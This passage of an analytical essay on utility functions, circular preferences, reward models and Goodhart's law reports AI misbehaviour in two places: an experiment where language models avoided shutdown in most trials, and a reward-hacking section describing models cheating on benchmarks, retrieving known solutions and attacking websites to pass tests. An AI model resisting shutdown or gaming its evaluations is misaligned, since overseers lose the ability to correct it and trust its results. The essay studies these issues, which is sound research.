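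Lexicographic priority is not always necessary. If a designer can cap the total value of the agent's work at 20, a bonus of 25 for obedience is enough. Lexicographic priority may also be insufficient, because the model fixes the person's instruction before the agent acts. An agent that could influence the instruction might get the same first number, for obedience, whether it obeyed an order to continue or an order to shut down. The second number, for the value of its work, would be higher if it were told to continue, so the agent would have a reason to prevent anyone from ordering a shutdown.

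Putting a rule first also works badly when an agent can't be sure whether an action will break it. Benavoli and his co-authors point out that an agent whose highest rule was "do not kill" might refuse to drive, since any drive carries some risk of killing someone. They think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this problem.

An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, tested something like lexicographic priority expressed in words. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority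 over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. This is encouraging, but only a few maths problems were at stake, and obeying a prompt is weak evidence of a stable order of priorities.

Thorstad doubts that the theorem rules out ordinary preferences. One of its assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. An agent with a single utility function that gives a low score to interfering would violate this assumption, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. He also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance, but he leaves open whether they are worth that loss.

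### Whether choices reveal exchange rates

Defenders of a single scale usually argue that people have to choose anyway, and that their choices show how they trade one good against another. Some institutions already publish rates for these trade-offs. As Eckersley notes, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a monetary value for a "statistical life", and the UK's National Health Service gives a value to each year of life, adjusted for its quality.

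Keeping such rates consistent can save more lives for the same money. Suppose one department pays $12 million for each life it saves, while another rejects measures that would save a life for $5 million. Moving $60 million from the first to the second would save twelve lives instead of five. Even someone who thinks life and money have no common unit should want to avoid that waste.

But the argument doesn't show that a correct rate existed before anyone chose one. The waste would be prevented if both departments used $6 million per life, or if both used $10 million. Choosing also doesn't require a complete scale. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes picking an option that is at least as good as every other from picking one that is not worse than any other. Someone who chooses law over music may only be judging that law is not worse, in which case the choice doesn't reveal an exchange rate.

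Repeated choices could provide better evidence. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a person forced to choose between incomparable options takes a weighted average of their utility functions, with weights that vary from one choice to the next. With the two functions for the careers, the person picks law whenever function 1 gets more than 66.7% of the weight. The raise lowers this threshold only to 65%, so it barely changes how often they pick law over music, even though they would always pick law with the raise over law without it.

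The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this pattern. If the person picks law and music equally often, the model gives the two careers equal scores, so law with the raise should beat music as often as it beats law without the raise. But ignorance could produce the same pattern. Someone with a complete ranking might easily compare two legal salaries and still make frequent mistakes when comparing law with music.

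Letting people decline to choose would provide more information. Benavoli and his co-authors simulated a chooser with two hidden utility functions that could select more than one option when the functions disagreed. From 100 such choices, their program recovered how each function ordered the options. Standard reward-model data can't be used this way, because annotators have to pick one response from each pair even if they find the two incomparable.

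## How well one number can predict circular choices

No utility function fits circular preferences exactly, but a single function may still predict most of an agent's choices. In the example of 30 options arranged in ten circles, a scale ordered 98% of the pairs correctly. In that figure, though, a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one. Hodge decomposition takes the strength of pairwise preferences into account and splits them into a part that scores can fit and a part that only goes round in circles.

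### Separating scores from circles

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) brought the technique to the study of rankings. The technique starts from the strength of preference within each pair. One measure of strength is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other, where 0 means an even split, 1 means the option is chosen 73% of the time, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%.

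Suppose someone prefers A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1. In the Bradley–Terry model each strength is a difference between two scores, so the strengths around any loop must cancel out:

(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0.

Here they add up to 6 instead. This total is the cycle sum. Spreading it evenly over the three pairs gives a circular part of 2 per pair, and scores can fit what remains:

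| Choice | Strength | Circular part | Part that scores fit | Actual rate | Rate the scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| C over A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 73% | 27% |

An option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, with losses counted as negative, divided by the number of options. If A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 1, then A scores 2/3, and B and C each score −1/3. Only the differences between scores matter, and they predict the strengths with the smallest possible sum of squared errors.

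The scores still predict the person's choices badly. A scores higher than C, although the person picks C over A 73% of the time, and B and C get equal scores, although the person nearly always picks B. The squared strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The circular part accounts for 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 of this, and the scores account for the other 2. So 86% of the squared strength is circular, a share that Jiang and colleagues call the cyclicity ratio.

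If all three strengths were 2, the cycle would be evenly balanced and every score would be zero, so the scores would predict an even split for every pair. Yet an observer who had watched a few rounds could predict each of the person's choices with 88% accuracy.

Other ways of fitting a scale do a little better. The ranking A, B, C predicts the more common choice in two of the three original pairs. But finding the ranking that disagrees least with the data is impractical for long lists, while the least-squares scores are easy to compute. A Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on equally many comparisons of each pair, would also rank A first, B second and C third. But it would predict that A is chosen over C about 62% of the time, when the true figure is 27%.

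The cyclicity ratio depends on how one measures strength. Log-odds weight nearly certain choices heavily, since raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds. If strength is instead the rate of choosing an option minus the rate of rejecting it, 94% of the squared strength in the example is circular.

### Where the circular part comes from

A cyclicity ratio means little without the number of options, because noise alone can produce a large circular part. Ten options make 45 pairs but only nine independent differences between scores, which leaves 36 independent loops. In general, n options have (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops, the same formula McCulloch gave for the number of crossings in his nets. If the strengths were independent random numbers with the same spread, the circular share would average 36/45, or 80%, for ten options and one third for three.

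Jiang and colleagues tried the method on Netflix customers' ratings of six films, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 when they measured strength as the share of viewers who rated one film higher minus the share who rated it lower, and 0.77 when they used the average difference in stars. Random strengths would give about 0.67 for six films. The paper also reports a ratio of 1.15 for a third measure, but a share of a total can't exceed 1, so these figures may contain an error.

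The film ratings are not evidence that any viewer had circular preferences. Each viewer gave a number of stars to each film they rated, so each viewer's ratings form a scale. If all the viewers had rated all six films in the same month, a single set of scores, the films' average ratings, would have fitted the average differences in stars exactly. Circles in the average differences can only arise because different viewers rated different pairs of films.

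The method can also show which part of a ranking is unreliable. In the Netflix data, the circular part was larger than the difference in scores for only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*. Jiang and colleagues expect circles to be common among similar options. For example, food lovers might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all might still prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A scale would then reliably rank the second group above the first, but not the foods within each group.

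When an experimenter has tested every pair, checking the loops of three is enough, because if all of those cancel out, longer loops do too. This isn't true when comparisons are missing. Jiang and colleagues draw a network of options in which every loop of three cancels out but a loop of six does not. An experimenter who skips some pairs and checks only loops of three could miss such a circle.

Exchange rates are an example of a set of strengths whose circular part is zero. The logarithm of the number of euros a dollar buys can serve as a strength. If a cycle sum weren't zero, a trader could make money by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, which is a money pump. Jiang and colleagues found no such loop among seven currencies in November 2007, so a single list of prices fitted all the rates. Trading could explain this, since traders have a reason to close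 any loop that opens. But the rates came from an online converter, which would also give this result if it calculated every rate from one base currency.

### Reward models with more detailed descriptions

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine when giving a reward model more information about each response can help it fit human choices better. A reward model turns a response into a list of features, called a representation, and then computes a score from those features, so it has to give the same score to any two responses with identical features.

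In their example, annotators as a group choose response 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, each two thirds of the time. Each strength is log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Response 1 has only the first of two features, response 2 has only the second, and response 3 has both. A model that detects only the first feature can't tell response 1 from response 3, so it predicts an even split between them. Detecting both features lets a model tell all three responses apart, but it still can't match the annotators' choices, because scores always give a cycle sum of zero.

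Dong and colleagues separate these two failures exactly. A reward model's excess loss is its average training penalty minus the penalty of an ideal predictor that knows every true choice rate. For a pair with true rate p and predicted rate q, the excess is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Now let m be the average of the true rates over all pairs that look the same to the model. Averaged over the data, the excess loss is

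D(p, q) = D(p, m) + D(m, q).

The term D(p, m) is the information that the representation discards. The term D(m, q) is the gap between the averaged rates and the model's predictions. The gap that remains with the best possible scores is disagreement that no scores can fit.

The best scores for the three responses are equal whether the model uses both features or only the first, so it predicts an even split for every pair. The excess loss is D(2/3, 1/2), or about 0.057 per pair of different responses. With both features, all of this loss is disagreement that no scores can fit. With only the first, responses 1 and 3 are indistinguishable, and on average they beat response 2 half the time, so all of the loss counts as discarded information.

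Dong and colleagues argue that this is a general trade-off. As a representation becomes richer, the model discards less information, but it also distinguishes more responses, so more circular preferences appear among them. They prove a somewhat weaker result. As features are added, a lower bound on the discarded information falls and a lower bound on the disagreement that the model cannot fit rises, but the disagreement itself need not rise at every step.

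They tested the idea on ratings of jokes (the Jester data), rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). In all three, adding dimensions to the representation reduced the discarded information but increased the unfittable disagreement. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. As with the films, each person's joke ratings or sushi rankings are transitive, so any circular preferences there come from combining different people's preferences.

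The finding about the total is hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues assume that a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a poorer one. A model that uses it could therefore ignore the new features and do as well as before, so its best possible loss can't be higher. If the measured loss rises, the cause must be something else, such as a fitting procedure that stops before it reaches the best scores or a restriction on which scores it may use. This objection doesn't affect the split, which seems useful. If most of a well-fitted model's loss is disagreement that no scores can fit, the developer has little to gain from better features.

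The same split applies to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. Dong and colleagues also considered whether developers could find a good representation by training it together with the scores while shifting the responses towards high-scoring ones. They proved that this needn't reduce either part of the loss, and the total loss rose in a ten-round simulation.

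### Redescribing the options

So far, the options have stayed the same from one pair to the next. Without that restriction, a utility function can fit any choices at all. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a simple recipe. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, divide A into two options according to what else was available:

| Option | Utility |
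|---|---|
| A when the alternative is B | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 2 |
| A when the alternative is C | 1 |

All three choices now go to the option with the higher number. If the observer divides B and C in the same way, the scores can also match the strengths. In the example with strengths 3, 2 and 1, "A when the alternative is B" could get 3 and "B when the alternative is A" could get 0, and the other pairs could be scored the same way. Each option then belongs to only one pair, so the preferences can't form a loop.

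The new utility function only records past choices and can't predict new ones. Ten options make 45 pairs, and treating each option as a different one in each pair produces 90 options. After watching 44 of the choices, an observer still knows nothing about the last one, because neither of its options has appeared before.

John Broome wanted to limit redescription so that transitivity would not become an empty requirement. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. It seems reasonable to treat "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward" as different outcomes, which makes Maurice's preferences transitive.

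Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Broome's rule is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference in Maurice's case, but whether Volkswagen is on offer doesn't affect what Fiat shares will earn, so Herb's preferences remain circular.

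Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and that only combinations of preferences can be. They cannot use Broome's rule, because it requires a judgement about which single preferences are rational. The rule can also be hard to apply. In one variation, Maurice would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. Filipović doubts that the rule can determine whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome.

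Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the followers of Hume. He argues that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything that matters to the agent, and that judging that description belongs to a separate theory. Filipović replies that the presence of Volkswagen does matter to Herb, so this standard would allow Herb's preferences. He suggests giving up redescription and accepting that transitivity is required only in some areas of life.

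To predict choices, an observer has to fix the descriptions in advance and use them for new choices as well as old ones, but doesn't have to decide what is rational, which Broome's rule requires. Mamou retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the large one. This circle fits a single scale if the large apple is worth 3, the orange 2 and the small apple 1, and embarrassment takes away 2.5 when the guest takes the bigger of two similar fruits. From these numbers, an observer would expect the guest to take the smaller of two pears, and to take the large apple when nobody else is there. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, so the description does more than restate the choices already seen.

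A description can help predict someone's choices even when it is a poor excuse for them. In another version of Filipović's example, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of the two countries' history in the Second World War. Filipović thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't accept this as a reason to treat Fiat as two different options. But an observer who knows what Herb expects can predict that he will also avoid other Italian companies when a German one is on offer.

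### Scoring whole histories

The other way to fit a utility function to any behaviour, as Rohin Shah pointed out, is to assign 1 to the whole history that the agent actually produces and 0 to every other history.

Suppose an agent makes ten choices between left and right, which gives 1,024 possible histories. After the first five choices, 32 are still possible. For each of the 32, some utility function ranks it highest and fits the agent's choices so far. An observer therefore has no reason to expect any particular sixth choice.

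Someone who already has the agent's program can do better with a function that gives a score of 1 to the action the program would take in each situation and 0 to all others. Maximising this function predicts every choice correctly. But writing the function requires running the program, so the function adds no information.

Any sequence of choices maximises some utility function over histories, so these functions help predict choices only when there are limits on how they score a history. One limit is that only the final state counts, so an agent that values money can't maximise its utility by paying to trade round a circle. That limit would be wrong for a hiker who walks in a loop back to the car, since the hiker cares about the walk. A function that adds up the scenery along the way would fit this behaviour and also predict which of two new trails the hiker will take.

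### What is lost without a scale

McCulloch thought that a scientific theory of value must "lead to prediction". When preferences are circular, as in his "unpredictable" animal, an observer can't work out an untested choice from the other choices.

The cycle sum measures this loss exactly. Take the person with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and suppose an observer has tested only A against B and B against C. If one set of scores fitted all three pairs, the strength of A over C would be 3 + 2 = 5, and the person would pick A over C more than 99% of the time. The true strength is −1, and the person picks A only 27% of the time. The prediction is wrong by 6, which is the cycle sum. In a loop of any length, the error from inferring the last strength from the others equals the cycle sum.

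A circle's effect on prediction therefore depends on its cycle sum. An agent with a cycle sum of 0.2 has no exact scale, but treating it as if it had one moves the predicted rate by at most five percentage points, a difference few experiments could detect. At the other extreme, McCulloch's animal makes the same choices every time, so its log-odds are infinite and a scale can get an untested choice completely wrong.

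If circles occur only within small groups of similar options, the scale still predicts choices between groups, and the observer needs extra tests only for choices within a group.

A theory can also predict untested choices without a scale. "More ertnog than" runs in a circle, but anyone who knows two objects' heights and masses can work out which is more ertnog, even if nobody has compared them before. Tversky's threshold model and mixtures of rankings can also predict new choices when they fit. McCulloch's claim is correct for theories that give each option a single number, but a theory with two numbers for each object and a rule for comparing objects can predict every comparison in the circle.

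## What happens when a stand-in for value is maximised

A scale that orders 98% of someone's choices correctly is a good predictor, but it could still be a bad goal. A system that maximises the scale searches for the option with the highest score, so if the scale badly overrates a few options, the search will tend to find them.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this 1996 rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

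Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which a basketball team that picks players by height can illustrate:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The tallest candidates include some who can't shoot |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | The tallest person in the country has a growth disorder and can hardly run |
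| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | The coach gives everyone thicker soles |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals manipulates the proxy | Candidates stand on tiptoe to be picked |

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also uses height as its example. In its account, regressional errors seem the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount high scores accordingly. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, since the proxy works well in every ordinary case.

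Reward models are also vulnerable to the causal mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and his co-authors thought their own models were too weak for the adversarial mechanism to occur, but that later models might not be.

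### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of them. In their example, a system recommends content to users, and the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The highest possible value is therefore 20, with each attribute at 5.

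Well-being is hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. Suppose that it starts with 1 on each of these and 7 on each of the others, that no attribute can go below zero, and that it shifts resources evenly:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
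| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the value, from 16 to 20. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers the value by 1.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Even if the proxy covered 99 attributes out of 100, the hundredth would end up at its minimum.

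How bad this is depends on how low the attributes can go and on how the trade-offs between them change. Suppose value is the sum of two attributes, x and y, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 2. A system that starts with both at zero and maximises x can never push x above 1, but it will keep lowering y to get closer. If y can fall to −100, the value ends up at about −99. If raising x by one unit always lowered y by one unit, the value would never change.

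The general condition for unlimited loss has two parts. First, for every level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommendation example as meeting this condition, but its loss is limited even without the floor at zero. Squaring makes negative well-being use up resources too, so the system would gain nothing by pushing it below zero.

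Their remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, the designer includes the attributes in which a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the table, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designer should switch the system off. Each step is an improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If the system can also hold the attributes outside the proxy constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. The designer never has to write down the whole utility function, but must know at every step which attributes are most worth increasing.

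### When selection is harmless, useless or harmful

A proxy that includes everything can still contain errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They work out what happens to the goal among options with higher and higher proxy scores. When the error is independent of the goal, the result depends on how common very large errors are.

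| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Harmless: the goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Useless after a point: the goal levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Harmful after a point: the goal rises, then falls |
| Power law | Power law, rarer extremes than the goal | Harmless: the proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, more frequent extremes than the goal | Harmful after a point |

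Under a power law, extreme values are fairly common. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, errors become only about six times rarer each time their size doubles.

If two options both score 1,000 but one has a goal value of 1 and the other 0, the better option has an error of 999 and the worse one an error of 1,000. Under an exponential distribution, the smaller error is more likely by a fixed factor, whatever the score, so the better option remains more likely. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal value levels off at about 0.9. Under a power law, the two errors are almost equally likely. A score of 1,000 then provides almost no evidence about the goal value, and the average falls back to 0.5, the same as without selection.

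A high correlation between a proxy and a goal therefore does little to show that the proxy is safe to maximise. If the correlation is 0.99 and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, their formula puts the threshold at roughly the top one in 50 billion. The rule of thumb is rough, and in one of their cases where the goal and error both follow power laws, the harm starts much later than it predicts.

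If the error is independent of the goal, however, even extreme selection does no worse on average than picking at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score. Selection does real damage only when errors tend to be largest for bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system also overstates value most when diversity and well-being are lowest.

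El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The setting with the highest estimated satisfaction, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of only 986. The highest actual satisfaction of any setting was 56,539.

When a proxy's errors depend on the goal, maximising the proxy can lower the goal even if extreme errors are rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which large errors go with low values of the goal, so selecting for high proxy scores drives the goal towards its minimum. The goal approaches that minimum faster when extreme errors are rarer, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest. Majka and El-Mhamdi also find a "benign" form of Goodhart's law for normal distributions, in which the correlation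 between proxy and goal disappears among the top scores but the goal keeps rising.

A designer rarely knows how a proxy's errors are distributed. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. But developers who don't know the breaking point can't know where to set the limit. The argument seems to support Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which is to check the goal itself during optimisation, at least as strongly as it supports a limit.

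### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent for a fixed objective to be safe. They compare an untrained robot that moves at random, which will probably fall over and do little harm, with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective, which may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

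In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let w be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the probability of a safe outcome that the designer requires, and p the chance that the agent will be able to bring about any given outcome. The objective must then contain at least

D(v, w) / p

bits of information about the designer's preferences. D is the same function that measured a reward model's excess loss, with logarithms to base 2. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The division by p comes from the designer not knowing which outcomes will turn out to be possible. The objective has to single out a safe outcome for each of roughly 1/p contingencies.

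Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the designer wants a safe outcome at least half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. D is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. An objective that size would fit on a phone, so the theorem is alarming only if the probabilities are much smaller.

Marklund and colleagues think they are. In their example, an AI agent maintains the software for a power grid, and an outcome is the whole future sequence of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to point to a safe one, however long its logs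 are.

Safe outcomes could still be rare enough, because nearly all possible sequences of logs are gibberish. A designer could normally rule out the gibberish with a short instruction, but the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would therefore learn nothing about an almost identical one. The independence assumption is very strong, since reward models are useful only because they generalise from some responses to others.

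Marklund and his co-authors acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for groups of outcomes that share the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that p may stay tiny, because similar outcomes are often possible or impossible together. But this depends on how outcomes are grouped. If all outcomes in which the grid keeps running formed one group, a capable agent could almost certainly reach it, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would be small. The theorems also assume that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about, that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the policy with the highest score.

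Limited optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the best behaviour available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. This resembles the penalty used in training to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. They prove that, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some amount of optimisation do better than that starting point. The proof assumes that, among the starting behaviours that look equally good to the uninformed agent, some are better than others. The result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation.

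### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an AI system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing what the measure was meant to reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases. In one, OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Later models learned from those answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

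Other cases involve deliberate cheating. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. In July, OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on tests. Another case closely fits Goodhart's law. The evaluation group METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider the model's test results a robust measure of its abilities.

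The rate at which AI models cheat varies widely. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gives models tools and opportunities to cheat, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another.

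There is suggestive but limited evidence that models cheat more as training pushes harder on a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points to one benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This comparison covers only one family of models, and the survey warns against pooling rates from different tests or inferring a trend with scale from them. Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two reports in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less.

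### When people adopt the proxy

People also maximise proxies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of science, where being a good scientist is hard to define and institutions count citations instead. A researcher may chase citations for the sake of a job while still caring about good science.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further step he calls value capture. Someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simple, often numerical version of them, and starts to be guided by that version instead. For example, a person might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the number of steps, even when a rest would do them more good. This differs from the drift between proxy and goal that Goodhart's law describes, because the person has adopted the proxy as their goal.

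This complicates the evidence for a single scale. A researcher who has come to care only about citations may choose between projects with perfect consistency, and a utility function would fit those choices very well. But the fit wouldn't show that the researcher's earlier values had a single scale, because the scale might have come from the citation count.

### Why Goodhart's law assumes a true scale

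The formal results all assume a true scale of value, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call U, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call G, and Marklund et al. call r*. Each proof measures the damage by how far the true value falls when a system maximises something else. The theorems alone therefore show that maximising a wrong number can be dangerous, but not that there is no right number to maximise.

Reward hacking isn't evidence against a true scale of value either. When a model looks up the answer to a programming problem, it is still clear that the goal was to solve the problem.

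In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking partly to squeezing many-sided human values into a single score. In one of their examples, a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. But it does so because it can't tell the proofs apart. A better evaluator could give them different scores and still use only one number, just as a utility function can depend on any number of considerations.

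### If every number is a proxy

The case against a single scale can be combined with Goodhart's law. No utility function exactly fits circular or incomplete preferences, so for an agent with such preferences, even the best possible numerical measure of value is a proxy. If maximising proxies is dangerous, so is maximising any such measure on the agent's behalf.

If a true scale of value exists, a designer with enough data and a good enough model can bring the error in a stand-in as close to zero as they like. But if preferences are circular, some error remains however much data the designer collects. The differences in score around a loop must add up to zero, so they can't match preferences that favour each option over the next.

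But maximising an inexact scale is not always dangerous. When a person's preferences are incomplete, some scales agree with every preference they do have, as the averaged scale for law and music did. A system that maximises that scale will never give the person something they consider worse than another available option. It will, however, give them music when an equally faithful scale would have given them law, so the objection is that the designer's arbitrary choice of scale has settled a question the person had left open.

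Circular preferences undermine a different step of the argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. A system that maximises a scale with A first and D last would choose A. The person would rather have C, but they would also rather have A than B, and B than C, so the scale does no worse than any other way of picking one option. For any finite list of options that the person can compare, some scale does equally well, because it can rank the options in the top circle above all the others.

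The danger returns if the designer fits a different scale. Suppose someone prefers A to B and A to C, each with strength 1, and B to C with strength 5. The least-squares scores are 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C. A system that maximises these scores will choose B, although the person prefers A to both B and C. The preferences aren't circular, but their strengths don't add up as a scale requires, and the fitting procedure lets B's large win over C outweigh its loss to A.

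Circular preferences also weaken the remedy of updating the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof relies on a utility function that rises at every step, so the process can never return to where it began. If the designer's preferences are circular, each update can seem an improvement while the world goes from A to C, then to B, then back to A.

So the combined argument supports caution more than a ban. It rules out an exact scale, but the damage from an inexact one depends on which options it scores wrongly and how hard a system searches for the highest score.

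### Mistaken orderings and cautious ones

An argument from an online discussion about whether to repair circular preferences tests this conclusion. One participant argued that consistency requires very little, only an ordering of possible worlds. If some world is acceptable, the designer can put it at the top, so a consistent system with unlimited power could bring about any acceptable world that an inconsistent system could.

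This is correct, but the designer must already know which world to put at the top. Like a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent actually does, the ordering is easy to write once someone has the answer.

The other side replied that a mistaken ordering could do far more harm than a less decisive aim. In their example, a designer has the right utility function except for a little random noise, and a nearly all-powerful system maximises that noisy function. The outcome could be close to the worst possible, whereas a system that left many comparisons undecided would let others make more choices.

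How dangerous a little noise is depends on the number of possible worlds. Suppose one world is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, and the designer's score for each world contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of an error above 1 is about one in 10^23. But a hundred yes-or-no facts can distinguish about 10^30 worlds, so around ten million worthless ones would score above 1, and one of them would very probably have the highest score. As in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, much of the danger arises because the errors are independent. If similar worlds had similar errors, there would be far fewer chances for a huge one.

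The reply is therefore a good argument against trusting one ordering completely, but it doesn't support circular preferences. A system with a consistent goal can also be cautious. It can be uncertain about what people want, stop short of the maximum, or, as the first participant suggested, put a high value on people keeping their power to choose.

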